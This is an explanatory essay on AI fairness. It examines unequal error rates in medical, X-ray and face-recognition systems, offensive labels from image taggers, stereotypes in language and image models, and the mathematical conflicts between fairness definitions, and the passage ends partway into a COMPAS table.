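On the first reading, the model is slightly unreliable for older patients. On the second, it could predict almost no visits, or more than ten, for a patient who makes three. The error for older patients is about 3.2 times as large on both readings, but an insurer deciding whether to use the model would need to know which one is correct.

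The comparison between 1.07 and 0.33 also seems to be based on only 91 patients. FairTest reported only two populations for this model, all the test patients and one subgroup, and the subgroup had 91 people in the test data. The general increase in error with age is based on many more patients.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that older patients' hospital visits were more variable. To check, they trained many versions of the model on random subsets of the data and used them to estimate a range for each patient's number of visits. A narrower range meant higher confidence in the prediction. They then remeasured the relationship between age and error separately for high- and low-confidence predictions.

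This is the same technique as comparing Berkeley applicants within a department, but with predictions grouped by confidence. Among high-confidence predictions, the correlation between age and error was close to zero, while among low-confidence predictions, the error still grew significantly with age. If the model were worse for older people regardless of how predictable they were, the error would have grown with age in both groups. Most of the problem therefore lies with patients whose visits the model cannot predict confidently, so the researchers suggest acting only on confident predictions.

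This is better at showing where the problem occurs than why. Versions of a model trained on different subsets also tend to give different predictions for patients who resemble few others in the data, so low confidence could come from a shortage of examples or from variable health. More records would help with a shortage, but variable health calls for new kinds of information, such as whether a patient has someone at home to look after them.

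### Predicting cost instead of need

A model's errors are measured against a record of the right answer, usually called the label. If the label is wrong more often for one group, the model can appear equally accurate for all groups even when it isn't. The best-known example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

These programmes give people with complex illnesses additional help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients most likely to benefit. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the scores from one widely used tool for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015.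 Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on the later cost of their care and then on how ill they were.

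| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool is well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score have roughly the same spending. An auditor who checked only cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the score that admits a patient to the programme automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

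The two results are consistent because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They had fewer operations in hospital and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including discrimination by doctors, a well-founded distrust of medicine, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Because of this gap, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

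The number of chronic conditions may be a skewed label too, since a person has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. That would probably make the true gap larger, because people who get less care have fewer chances of a diagnosis. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed the gap. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

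To test whether the label was the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
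| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The maker of the original tool confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%. This is unusually good evidence that the choice of label was a cause of the disparity. The researchers could produce it because they had the tool's inputs, its predictions and a separate record of patients' health, a combination outsiders rarely get.

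The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test.

Predicting cost was still a fairly reasonable choice, so this result could arise without anyone being careless. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and an industry comparison had evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

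### Chest X-rays

Chest X-ray software combines several of these problems, which are hard to separate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three large public image collections, from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on a combined set of 707,626 images. The networks received only the images, not the patient's race, sex, age or insurance.

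The study focuses on the label "no finding", which means the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A "positive" here means no disease was found, the reverse of the usual medical meaning, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the software classifies as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the share of ill patients who get this result the underdiagnosis rate.

In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, the software missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

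The pattern differed in the NIH data, where the software missed more illness in men and in people over 80. The result for people over 80 may be unreliable because it involved only 37 test images labeled "no finding". The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, so its patients are unlike those of an ordinary hospital.

The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms, so the software erred towards classifying these patients as healthy. If their X-rays had simply been harder to classify, both kinds of error should have been more common.

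A shortage of examples can't fully explain this, because 48% of the Boston images are of women. The labels may be part of the reason. A program extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also contain doctors' biases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose women, Black patients and poorer patients in other areas of medicine. If radiologists missed some illnesses in these groups, those patients would be labeled healthy. The software would learn to miss the same kinds of illness, and the study would score its answers as correct.

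Age probably works differently. Few people under 20 in these collections are ill, so a model that can recognise a young person's chest may learn to guess "healthy", which is usually right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 younger patients are ill and the software misses 40, while 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill and it misses 120. It also correctly clears 810 healthy younger people and 320 healthy older ones. The software then misses 40% of ill younger patients and only 20% of ill older ones, even though its "healthy" results are wrong about 5% of the time for younger patients and 27% of the time for older ones.

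- Of the ill patients, it misses 40% of the younger and 20% of the older.
- Of the patients it clears, 40 of 850 younger people (5%) are actually ill, compared with 120 of 440 older people (27%).

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that younger patients who are ill are more likely to be missed than older ones, even though a clear result is more likely to be correct for a younger patient. They found the same kind of reversal for sex. A similar conflict between error rates with different denominators drove the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

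Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that missed cases put members of a group at a disadvantage even when the software is slower to suspect illness in that group because the group has less of it. Someone could argue that the software is right to do this, but the researchers' argument seems better for software that decides who sees a doctor first, because an ill patient needs treatment just as much, however healthy other people of the same age are.

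### Newer X-ray models compared with radiologists

If skewed labels partly cause unequal error rates, a model trained without disease labels might do better. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They mainly studied CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports. A user gives it an X-ray and two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence fits the image better.

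The researchers compared the model with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. For three common findings, it was about as accurate as the radiologists or better. But the share of ill patients missed differed more between groups for the model than for the radiologists, whether patients were grouped by sex, age, race, or race and sex together.

The same problem appeared in the Boston data, where the model wrongly called ill women aged 18 to 40 healthy about 20 percentage points more often than ill women over 80. It also appeared in a Spanish collection. Among the 48 findings checked there, all of which the model could identify reasonably well, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45.

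Training without disease labels did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. CheXzero, which learned from radiologists' reports instead, had smaller gaps than a conventional model of similar accuracy on data from Boston, where it was trained, but generally larger ones on data from other hospitals. Using reports may not have reliably helped because any illness that radiologists tended to overlook in some patients would be missing from the text too.

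Yang and colleagues also found that the model's internal representation of an X-ray contains a good deal of demographic information about the patient. A simple classifier using this representation scored 0.92 at identifying women and 0.78 at identifying Black patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Radiologists who looked at the same 480 images could usually tell a patient's sex but identified race little better than chance. The model could therefore be using race or age as a shortcut to detect disease, though the study doesn't show that it does.

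The comparison with radiologists is valuable because studies of unequal error seldom have a human benchmark, but it probably rests on very few Black patients. About 5% of the images in the Stanford collection are of Black patients. If the 666 test images are similar, only about 36 show Black patients, and fewer still show Black patients with any particular disease. The study's p-values are extremely small, one of them around 10⁻²⁰⁶, but they probably reflect 1,000 resamplings of the same few patients. The age gaps in the larger collections are much better established than the racial gap between the model and the radiologists.

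### Language models that give everyone the same answer

Hospitals are also starting to use language models to read patients' notes and answer questions about them. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on records from a large American hospital. In one task, the models decided whether an emergency patient needed immediate treatment, and in the other, whether an inpatient should receive opioid painkillers.

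They wrote 13 versions of each case. One left out race and gender, and each of the other 12 put the patient in a different group, such as Black women or Asian men, without changing the medical details. They also made versions with less of the medical history, for a total of 50,427 test prompts.

Adappanavar and colleagues warn that a useless model can score well on fairness. Language models in medicine often default to the safest answer, which in the emergency task is that everyone needs immediate treatment. A model that always gives this answer has equal selection rates for all groups. It also meets equalized odds, because in every group it catches all the urgent cases and raises a false alarm for all the non-urgent ones. Half of the test cases were urgent, so it would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers therefore combine fairness and accuracy in one score. They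 report that a small amount of extra training on the tasks stopped the models from defaulting to the safe answer and improved their accuracy without making them less fair.

The models' fairness scores stayed fairly steady when the researchers compressed them to run on cheaper computers, but got much worse when the prompts contained less medical information. This may be because the models rely more on race and gender when they have little other information. If so, the risk would be greatest when a patient has just arrived and staff know little about them.

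Because this kind of test keeps the medical details the same, any change in the answer must come from the words describing race or gender, which is good evidence of bias. But the test can't detect errors that arise because real groups of patients have different symptoms or worse records. A model's answers could be unaffected by the word "Black" and still be wrong more often for Black patients. The four models are also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence of how the best current systems behave.

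### Police face recognition

Outside medicine, some of the largest known gaps in error rates are in face recognition, where false matches are the main concern. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a shoplifter.

When police search for a face, the software compares it with stored photographs and gives each photograph a similarity score. It returns those that score above a threshold as possible matches for an officer to check. A false positive here means that a search returned a possible match for someone who is not in the database.

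Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the country's national database of custody photographs, and the results became public in December 2025. At one of the lower thresholds, the false positive rate varied enormously:

| Person searched for | False positive rate | Searches with a false match, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
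| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

Among Black people, the figures for men and women differ by a factor of about 25, which the overall figure does not show. As with the hiring software, an audit by race alone would not have shown who was most affected.

A higher threshold reduces false matches but also loses correct ones. Police leaders raised the threshold after learning of the problem, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the decision was reversed. The police wanted more matches, but the extra false ones mainly harmed Black and Asian people.

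Training data are one likely cause of such gaps. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this problem, probably because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces.

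## Unwarranted associations: offensive labels and stereotyped outputs

A label such as "gorilla" does harm through its content even if no one acts on it, unlike a false match in a police face search, which is harmful because an officer may act on it.

### How an image tagger learns an insulting label

An image tagger gives each photograph a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its developers train it on photographs that people have labelled. After each one, the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label.

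This formula ignores which wrong labels the model favoured. Suppose a photograph shows a person, and two models both give the label "person" a probability of 20%:

| | "Person" | "Dog" | "Gorilla" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.61 |
| Model B | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.61 |

Both models get the same penalty, so training does nothing extra to discourage the insulting mistake. Developers could penalize particular mistakes more heavily, but they would have to think of those mistakes first. With 10,000 labels and 20 groups of people, there are 200,000 pairings to consider.

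Equal penalties explain why training fails to prevent such mistakes, but not why a tagger makes them in the first place. One cause is having too few training photographs of Black people. Suppose 1,000 training photographs have a dark, face-like shape in the middle, and 900 of them show gorillas while 100 show Black people. A model that has learned little beyond this shape will get the lowest loss by giving "gorilla" a probability of 90%. But people who use a photo app upload many more pictures of their friends than of gorillas, so the model's guess will nearly always be wrong there.

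Labels also become attached to backgrounds, clothes and colours. The training data don't mark which part of a picture the label refers to, so anything that often appears alongside an object can become evidence for it. This can produce stereotypes even if no caption in the training data is sexist, and *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang et al., 2023) describes two ways it happens. If the tags name a group, the system links the group to whatever its members often appear with, and may tag a woman on a snowboard as a man. If the tags name something else, such as a job, the system links the job to people's appearance. Long hair is more common among women, so a tagger trained mostly on pictures of female nurses may tag a long-haired doctor as a nurse.

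### Google Photos since 2015

In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, tweeted a screenshot of the gorilla label on pictures of himself and a friend. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, a senior Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied about two hours later and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. Zunger also said that the app had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals.

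Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees who had worked on the technology said the error occurred because the training collection had too few photographs of Black people and the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release. Their account fits the mechanism above, but it rests on two people's recollections.

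In 2023 the newspaper tested Google Photos and three rivals with a collection of 44 images.

| Product | Search for gorillas | Searches for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found nothing | Found most animals, but no monkeys or other apes |
| Apple Photos | Found only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape | Found most animals, but few primates |
| Amazon Photos | Returned many kinds of primate | Returned similarly broad results |
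| Microsoft OneDrive | Found nothing | Found nothing |

Google confirmed that it had turned off labels for monkeys and apes because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. Apple declined to comment. Both companies' apps could find lemurs, which look less like people.

The test can't show whether Google's model would still confuse Black people with gorillas, because the app never applies the label. Some evidence suggests the model could recognise the animal. When the reporters gave a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web using a photograph, it didn't name the animal but did return pictures of other gorillas. The newspaper also reported that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests years after the Photos incident. A person familiar with the matter said that Google fixed this before customers had access to the product.

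The 2023 test appears to be the latest one published, and Google has since added a search feature called Ask Photos to the app. In Ask Photos, Google's Gemini models handle complicated requests, while the older search technology returns quick results for simple ones. After complaints, the company agreed to add a switch that restores the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The two kinds of search may return different results for "gorilla".

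### FairTest's image tagger experiment

Tramèr and colleagues looked for offensive labels in a ready-made tagger that could apply 200 different tags. They gave it 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of white people from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and took five labels for each photograph. FairTest used half of the photographs to find the labels most strongly associated with race, and the other half, 1,324 photographs, to check them. These are some of the results from the second half:

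| Label | Photographs of Black people | Photographs of white people |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 2% | 0% |
| Cart | 4% | 0% |
| Drum | 4% | 0% |
| Helmet | 8% | 3% |
| Face powder | 1% | 10% |
| Lipstick | 1% | 4% |
| Person | 96% | 99% |

None of the photographs labelled "cattle" showed a farm animal. If about half of the checked photographs showed Black people, 2% is only around 14 pictures. The gap is statistically significant even after a correction for testing many labels, but its size is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues did not establish the cause. Fields or dirt roads like those in the tagger's pictures of cattle might have triggered the label, but nobody tested this.

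Labels for objects that could have been in the pictures are harder to interpret. Perhaps 8% of the Black people were wearing helmets, in which case the tagger was right and the gap came from the selection of photographs in ImageNet.

The tagger omitted the label "person" for 4% of Black people and 1% of white people. Every photograph showed a person, so this gap is an unequal error rate. The tagger may sometimes have omitted the label because five others scored higher, but that would still make it less reliable at labelling Black people as people. Katzman and colleagues give almost the same example, a tagger that applies "human" more accurately to white people, as a way of measuring whether a system demeans a group. The two percentages can therefore be evidence of both unequal errors and a representational harm.

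### Links learned from clicks and captions

Systems can also learn offensive associations from the behaviour of their users. In a study published in 2013, the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for more than 2,000 real names on Google and the Reuters website to examine the adverts that appeared. Many came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters site, 60% of the company's adverts for names given mostly to Black babies contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for names given mostly to white babies. These adverts could appear even if the company had no arrest record for anyone with that name.

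Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had assigned its adverts by surname, not first name. But Google's system let an advertiser submit several versions of an advert, and gradually showed the most-clicked versions more often. If people clicked more on the "arrest" version after searching for a Black-sounding name, the system would increasingly show it for those searches, without anyone at either company having chosen this. Sweeney had no access to the click data, so this explanation remained plausible but unconfirmed.

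Captions are another source. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images on the internet, just as CheXzero learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports. Neither model has a fixed list of labels, so the user has to supply them.

OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces. They offered it ordinary labels for race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave a non-human label to about 5% of all the faces. The rate was about 14% for Black people's faces and below 8% for every other racial group.

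The crime-related labels followed a different pattern. CLIP gave them to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. But it gave them to about 25% of white people and 16% of Black people, the opposite of what American racial stereotypes would suggest.

The audit also showed that the results depend heavily on the available labels. About 35% of children aged 3 to 9 got a non-human or crime-related label. When the researchers added the label "child", this fell to about 4% with the same model and photographs. Many of the insulting labels had apparently been the closest match in a list that contained nothing suitable for a child. The percentages are therefore limited evidence about CLIP itself, since a developer would have little reason to offer "thief" as a label in a photo app. But the drop also means that a developer can cause offensive results just by writing a poor list.

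### Language models and image generators

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, usually with the same kind of loss as an image tagger. If 90% of the sentences that mention a nurse continue with "she" and 10% with "he", the model minimizes its loss by giving the two words those probabilities. It therefore learns to associate nurses with women as part of learning to predict text.

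Generating an output can make the association stronger. If a model gives "she" a 90% probability and always chooses the most likely word, it will write "she" 100% of the time. Image generators similarly fill in details that a request leaves out, such as the sex of a judge, based on the captioned pictures they were trained on. In 2023, Bloomberg found that about 3% of the judges generated by Stable Diffusion were women, compared with about 34% of American judges.

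In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) point out that because generative models tend towards likely outputs, they produce the most common picture of a culture more often than less common ones. They cite studies in which image generators made cultures look exotic or mixed up their details.

AI companies train their chatbots to reject prejudiced statements, which changes how a model answers direct questions but can leave the underlying associations in place. Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 by giving language models the same content in African American English and standard American English. The models mostly produced favourable adjectives when asked directly about Black people, but much more negative ones when simply given text in African American English. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the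 defendant, the models convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard English. Training on human feedback weakened the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones.

Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations for use on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave a model two names and a list of words, and told it to write one of the names next to each word. Suppose eight words concern work and eight concern home. If the model pairs Ben with six work words and two home words, and Julia with the reverse, the score is 6/8 + 6/8 − 1, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word.

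The models showed stereotyped associations for race, gender, religion and health, even though they did well on standard tests with more direct questions about bias. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4, for instance, tended to recommend people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and people with other names for clerical ones.

These tests force the model to divide words or jobs between two people, which makes a weak preference look stronger than it would in ordinary use. The models tested are also several generations old by late 2026. The newer models in *AgentFairBench* nearly always met the four-fifths rule. That is reassuring for decisions about single applicants, but it doesn't show what the same models write about groups in ordinary conversation.

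An incident in France suggests that the problem has survived in at least one major product. In August 2026, users noticed that Google's AI search tool gave very different advice depending on the nationality they mentioned (Euronews, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, 2026). Imperatrice (2026) repeated the experiment with several models and nationalities in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* ("I am with an Algerian"), whose title is the kind of sentence that could set off an alarmed reply.

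The users changed only the word in the request that named a group, as *mFARM* does. But a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and people are more likely to post a shocking reply than a dull one. The screenshots therefore show that such answers occur, though they are weak evidence of how often.

### Whether anyone can count this kind of harm

FairTest's percentages make offensive labels look as easy to measure as selection rates. Katzman and colleagues reviewed the methods that researchers use for image taggers and sorted them into five types. Each one would reveal something different about the tagger in the FairTest experiment:

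| Type of method | What an analyst does | Use on the FairTest tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Looks for labels or pairings already known to be offensive | Finds "gorilla", but finds "cattle" only if someone put it on the list |
| Distribution | Compares how often each group gets each label | Finds 2% against 0% for "cattle" |
| Performance | Compares accuracy between groups | Finds 96% against 99% for "person" |
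| Perturbation | Changes one feature of a picture and checks whether the label changes | Could show whether skin colour or the background leads to "cattle" |
| Internals | Examines what the model reacts to inside the picture | Could show which part of the picture leads to "cattle" |

Katzman and colleagues also describe four types of representational harm. A system can stereotype a group, demean it, erase it, or "reify" it, which means treating a social category such as gender as if it were fixed and visible. They argue that all five methods can measure all four harms, so no method is definitive and an analyst has to state which harm a number is meant to measure. This seems right for the tagger. An analyst could report the same figures of 96% and 99% as a fault in recognition or as evidence that the system demeans Black people, but only the second description explains why a gap for "person"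 matters more than an equal gap for "chair".

Offensive labels are hard to count because they are rare. If an auditor runs 1,405 photographs of Black people through a tagging system and it never returns "gorilla", the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 470, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the audit would almost certainly find nothing, but an app that tagged 100 million such photographs would apply the label about 1,000 times. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team at Google after the 2015 incident, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will come to light.

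Comparing rates between groups can also miss the harm an offensive label does. A tagger that labelled one in 1,000 people of every race as gorillas would have no disparity. The label would still be an existing racist insult to Black users, while white users would probably just find it odd.

Offensive labels have no accepted limit comparable to the four-fifths rule. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures and found little guidance on what result should lead a developer to change a system. They also found that 321 of the 367 fairness measures assessed the model or its output, and that many measures were disconnected from where people experience the harm.

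Katzman and colleagues place the harm of these outputs in a group's standing in society, so it affects every member of the group and not just the person in the photograph. Corvi and colleagues argue that a demeaning output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy at the moment the system produces it. They contrast this view with a 2024 paper by Chien and Danks, who look for the harm in psychological states, such as stress or how people feel about their own identity.

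The theories disagree about when the harm to Alciné began. Corvi and colleagues would say the label was already harmful when the app generated it. On the other account, the harm began when Alciné saw the label, and spread to other people who read the tweet. The first view is much more convenient for a developer, who can count outputs without interviewing anyone. But it assumes entrenchment by definition, so the count provides no evidence that people's beliefs or a group's standing changed. A developer can reasonably use the count to find faults, but measuring the effect on society would require studies of people.

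### Who decides that a label demeans

Almost everyone would agree that the label "gorilla" demeans a Black person, but "cattle" is less obviously offensive. Tramèr and colleagues say only that "cattle" might draw a developer's attention because it could have negative connotations. American slaveholders listed enslaved people alongside livestock in their inventories, so someone who knows this history may find the label much worse than someone who doesn't.

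Katzman and colleagues explain the harm of tagging Black people as gorillas through the history of that comparison. The tag and the photograph are offensive only together. The history also explains why labelling a white person a seal is a less serious error. A weakness of this approach is that someone has to know the relevant history for every group and every label.

Corvi and colleagues try to make the judgement more systematic with speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying something, such as promising, warning or insulting. They list dozens of patterns by which language can stereotype, demean or erase a group. One pattern, which they class as dehumanising, is equating a person or group with an animal. They say that image tags can count as generated language, so "gorilla" and "cattle" both fit this pattern.

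The label "seal" on a white person's face also seems to fit this pattern. To exclude it, an analyst would have to argue that it doesn't disempower anyone because of their group, which requires the same historical knowledge. The theory gives annotators a useful checklist, but they still need judgement. It also helps little with the "person" gap, because Corvi and colleagues deal with individual outputs and leave differences in frequency or accuracy to later work.

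Engelmann and Susser think the question is political. They draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can interact with one another as equals. This requires both adequate resources and freedom from established social norms that treat some groups as inferior. On this view, an output is unjust if it helps keep a group in a lower position. Fraser writes that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and Engelmann and Susser conclude that the public has to settle such questions by argument.

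This account gives a good reason for distinguishing between tagging a person as a gorilla and tagging a dog as a horse, since only the first calls someone's equal standing into question. It is less convincing for a single mistake in a private photo album, which hardly stops anyone from taking part in society. Applying it there means treating the mistake as part of a wider pattern, which makes the software's own contribution hard to isolate.

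Engelmann and Susser point out that a company that consults the affected group usually chooses whom to ask, what they may discuss and whether their answers change anything. Members of a group also disagree, and common training methods combine their ratings into a single score that can hide the disagreement. Under Fraser's standard, even a demand the group does make should be rejected if it would subordinate other people. Working through these problems takes time, and a developer who has to release a product next month needs a provisional answer. Google's failure was simpler, if the former employees are right, because too few people had tried the feature for anyone to notice a clearly offensive label.

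### True but stereotyped associations

Some stereotyped outputs are accurate. Engelmann and Susser discuss 2013 research by Safiya Noble, who found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce at the time. Engelmann and Susser argue that such results can still reinforce the idea that women belong in lower-status jobs, so there is a case for showing a more varied set of pictures. But they acknowledge reasonable arguments against doing so, including the harm to reliability and trust.

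The strongest argument for leaving accurate results alone is that a search engine or image generator should show the world as it is. If half the nurses pictured were men, someone who wanted to know who works as a nurse would get a false impression. Engelmann and Susser reply that accuracy is the wrong standard when the reality is unjust. The disagreement is then about which realities are unjust and who may correct them, and a company that adjusts its pictures without saying so decides this for its users.

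Many stereotypes that people defend as accurate are exaggerated or false. Stable Diffusion's images of judges included a far higher share of men than there is among real judges. Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across thousands of occupations and social roles, although American census data show no systematic age gap between working men and women. When the researchers had ChatGPT write CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men. These depictions are inaccurate, so people can object to them without relying on a theory of justice.

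A stereotype's accuracy about a group is also a poor defence of an output about one person. Most nurses are women, but a tagger that calls a female doctor a nurse has labelled her incorrectly. This defence rarely applies to image taggers, because they nearly always describe particular people.

In the remaining cases, the tags are correct but the system applies them unevenly. Katzman and colleagues cite a finding that some taggers tend to describe men by their profession and women by their appearance, and they consider this harmful even when every tag is correct. For example, there is nothing wrong with tagging the lipstick a woman is wearing in a photograph, but it is more objectionable if she is also wearing a stethoscope and the system tags only the lipstick.

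## Why a single fairness definition does not cover all three

A system can pass a fairness test for one of the three problems and fail a test for another, so one test is not enough. Two invented hiring programs and an invented photo tagger illustrate this.

### Two hiring programs and a photo tagger

Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants for a job. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 200 are. The first program makes errors at the same rates in both groups, rejecting 20% of qualified applicants and selecting 10% of unqualified ones.

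| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified but selected | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 720 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

This equal-errors program satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its impact ratio is 24 ÷ 45, or 0.53, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

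Suppose the employer switches to a program that selects 45% of group B as well. That is 450 people, but only 200 in group B are qualified, so at least 250 of those selected are unqualified. The false positive rate for group B is then at least 250 ÷ 800, or 31%, compared with 10% for group A. If the program still misses 20% of the qualified applicants, the rate is 36%.

The employer could instead cut group A's selection rate to 24%. It would then select only 240 people from group A and reject at least 260 of the group's 500 qualified people, which is a false negative rate of at least 52%. Both equal-selection programs have an impact ratio of 1 but unequal error rates.

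The photo tagger processes 1,000 photographs of people from each group and correctly labels 995 from each group "person". It labels the other five from group A "bicycle" and the other five from group B "ape". The groups get the label "person" equally often, and the tagger is equally accurate for both.

Counting wrong labels is not enough to show which errors matter. Suppose a classifier labels five people in one group as bicycles and five as apes, but makes neither error in the other group. The two gaps are the same size, so an auditor can tell which one matters only by knowing what it means to call a person an ape.

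### When equal selection and equal errors are compatible

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate (p), its false positive rate (FPR) and its true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of qualified people who are selected:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

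For the equal-errors program, the gap in selection rates is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21, the difference between 45% and 24%. The gap disappears only if one of the two factors is zero, which means that either the groups have the same base rate or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the program selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, so it is no better than choosing at random.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this result and illustrates it with an invented bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. If the bank shortlists 30% of each group at random, it meets both statistical parity and equalized odds.

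A bank that can identify 70% of the good payers among both experienced and young workers has to choose between equal error rates and equal shortlisting rates. If it wrongly shortlists 30% of the bad payers in each group, it shortlists 43% of all experienced workers and 34% of all young workers. If it instead shortlists 30% of each group, it wrongly includes 10% of the bad payers among experienced workers and 26% of the bad payers among young workers.

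More accurate predictions make this conflict worse, because TPR − FPR grows as a program improves. If the equal-errors program missed 2% of qualified applicants and selected 1% of unqualified ones, it would select 49.5% of group A and 20.4% of group B, so the impact ratio would fall from 0.53 to 0.41.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict is between error rates and precision. It came to light through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The questionnaire used to produce the score does not ask about race.

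For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted any score above 4 as "higher risk", so a false positive is a person who scored above 4 but did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
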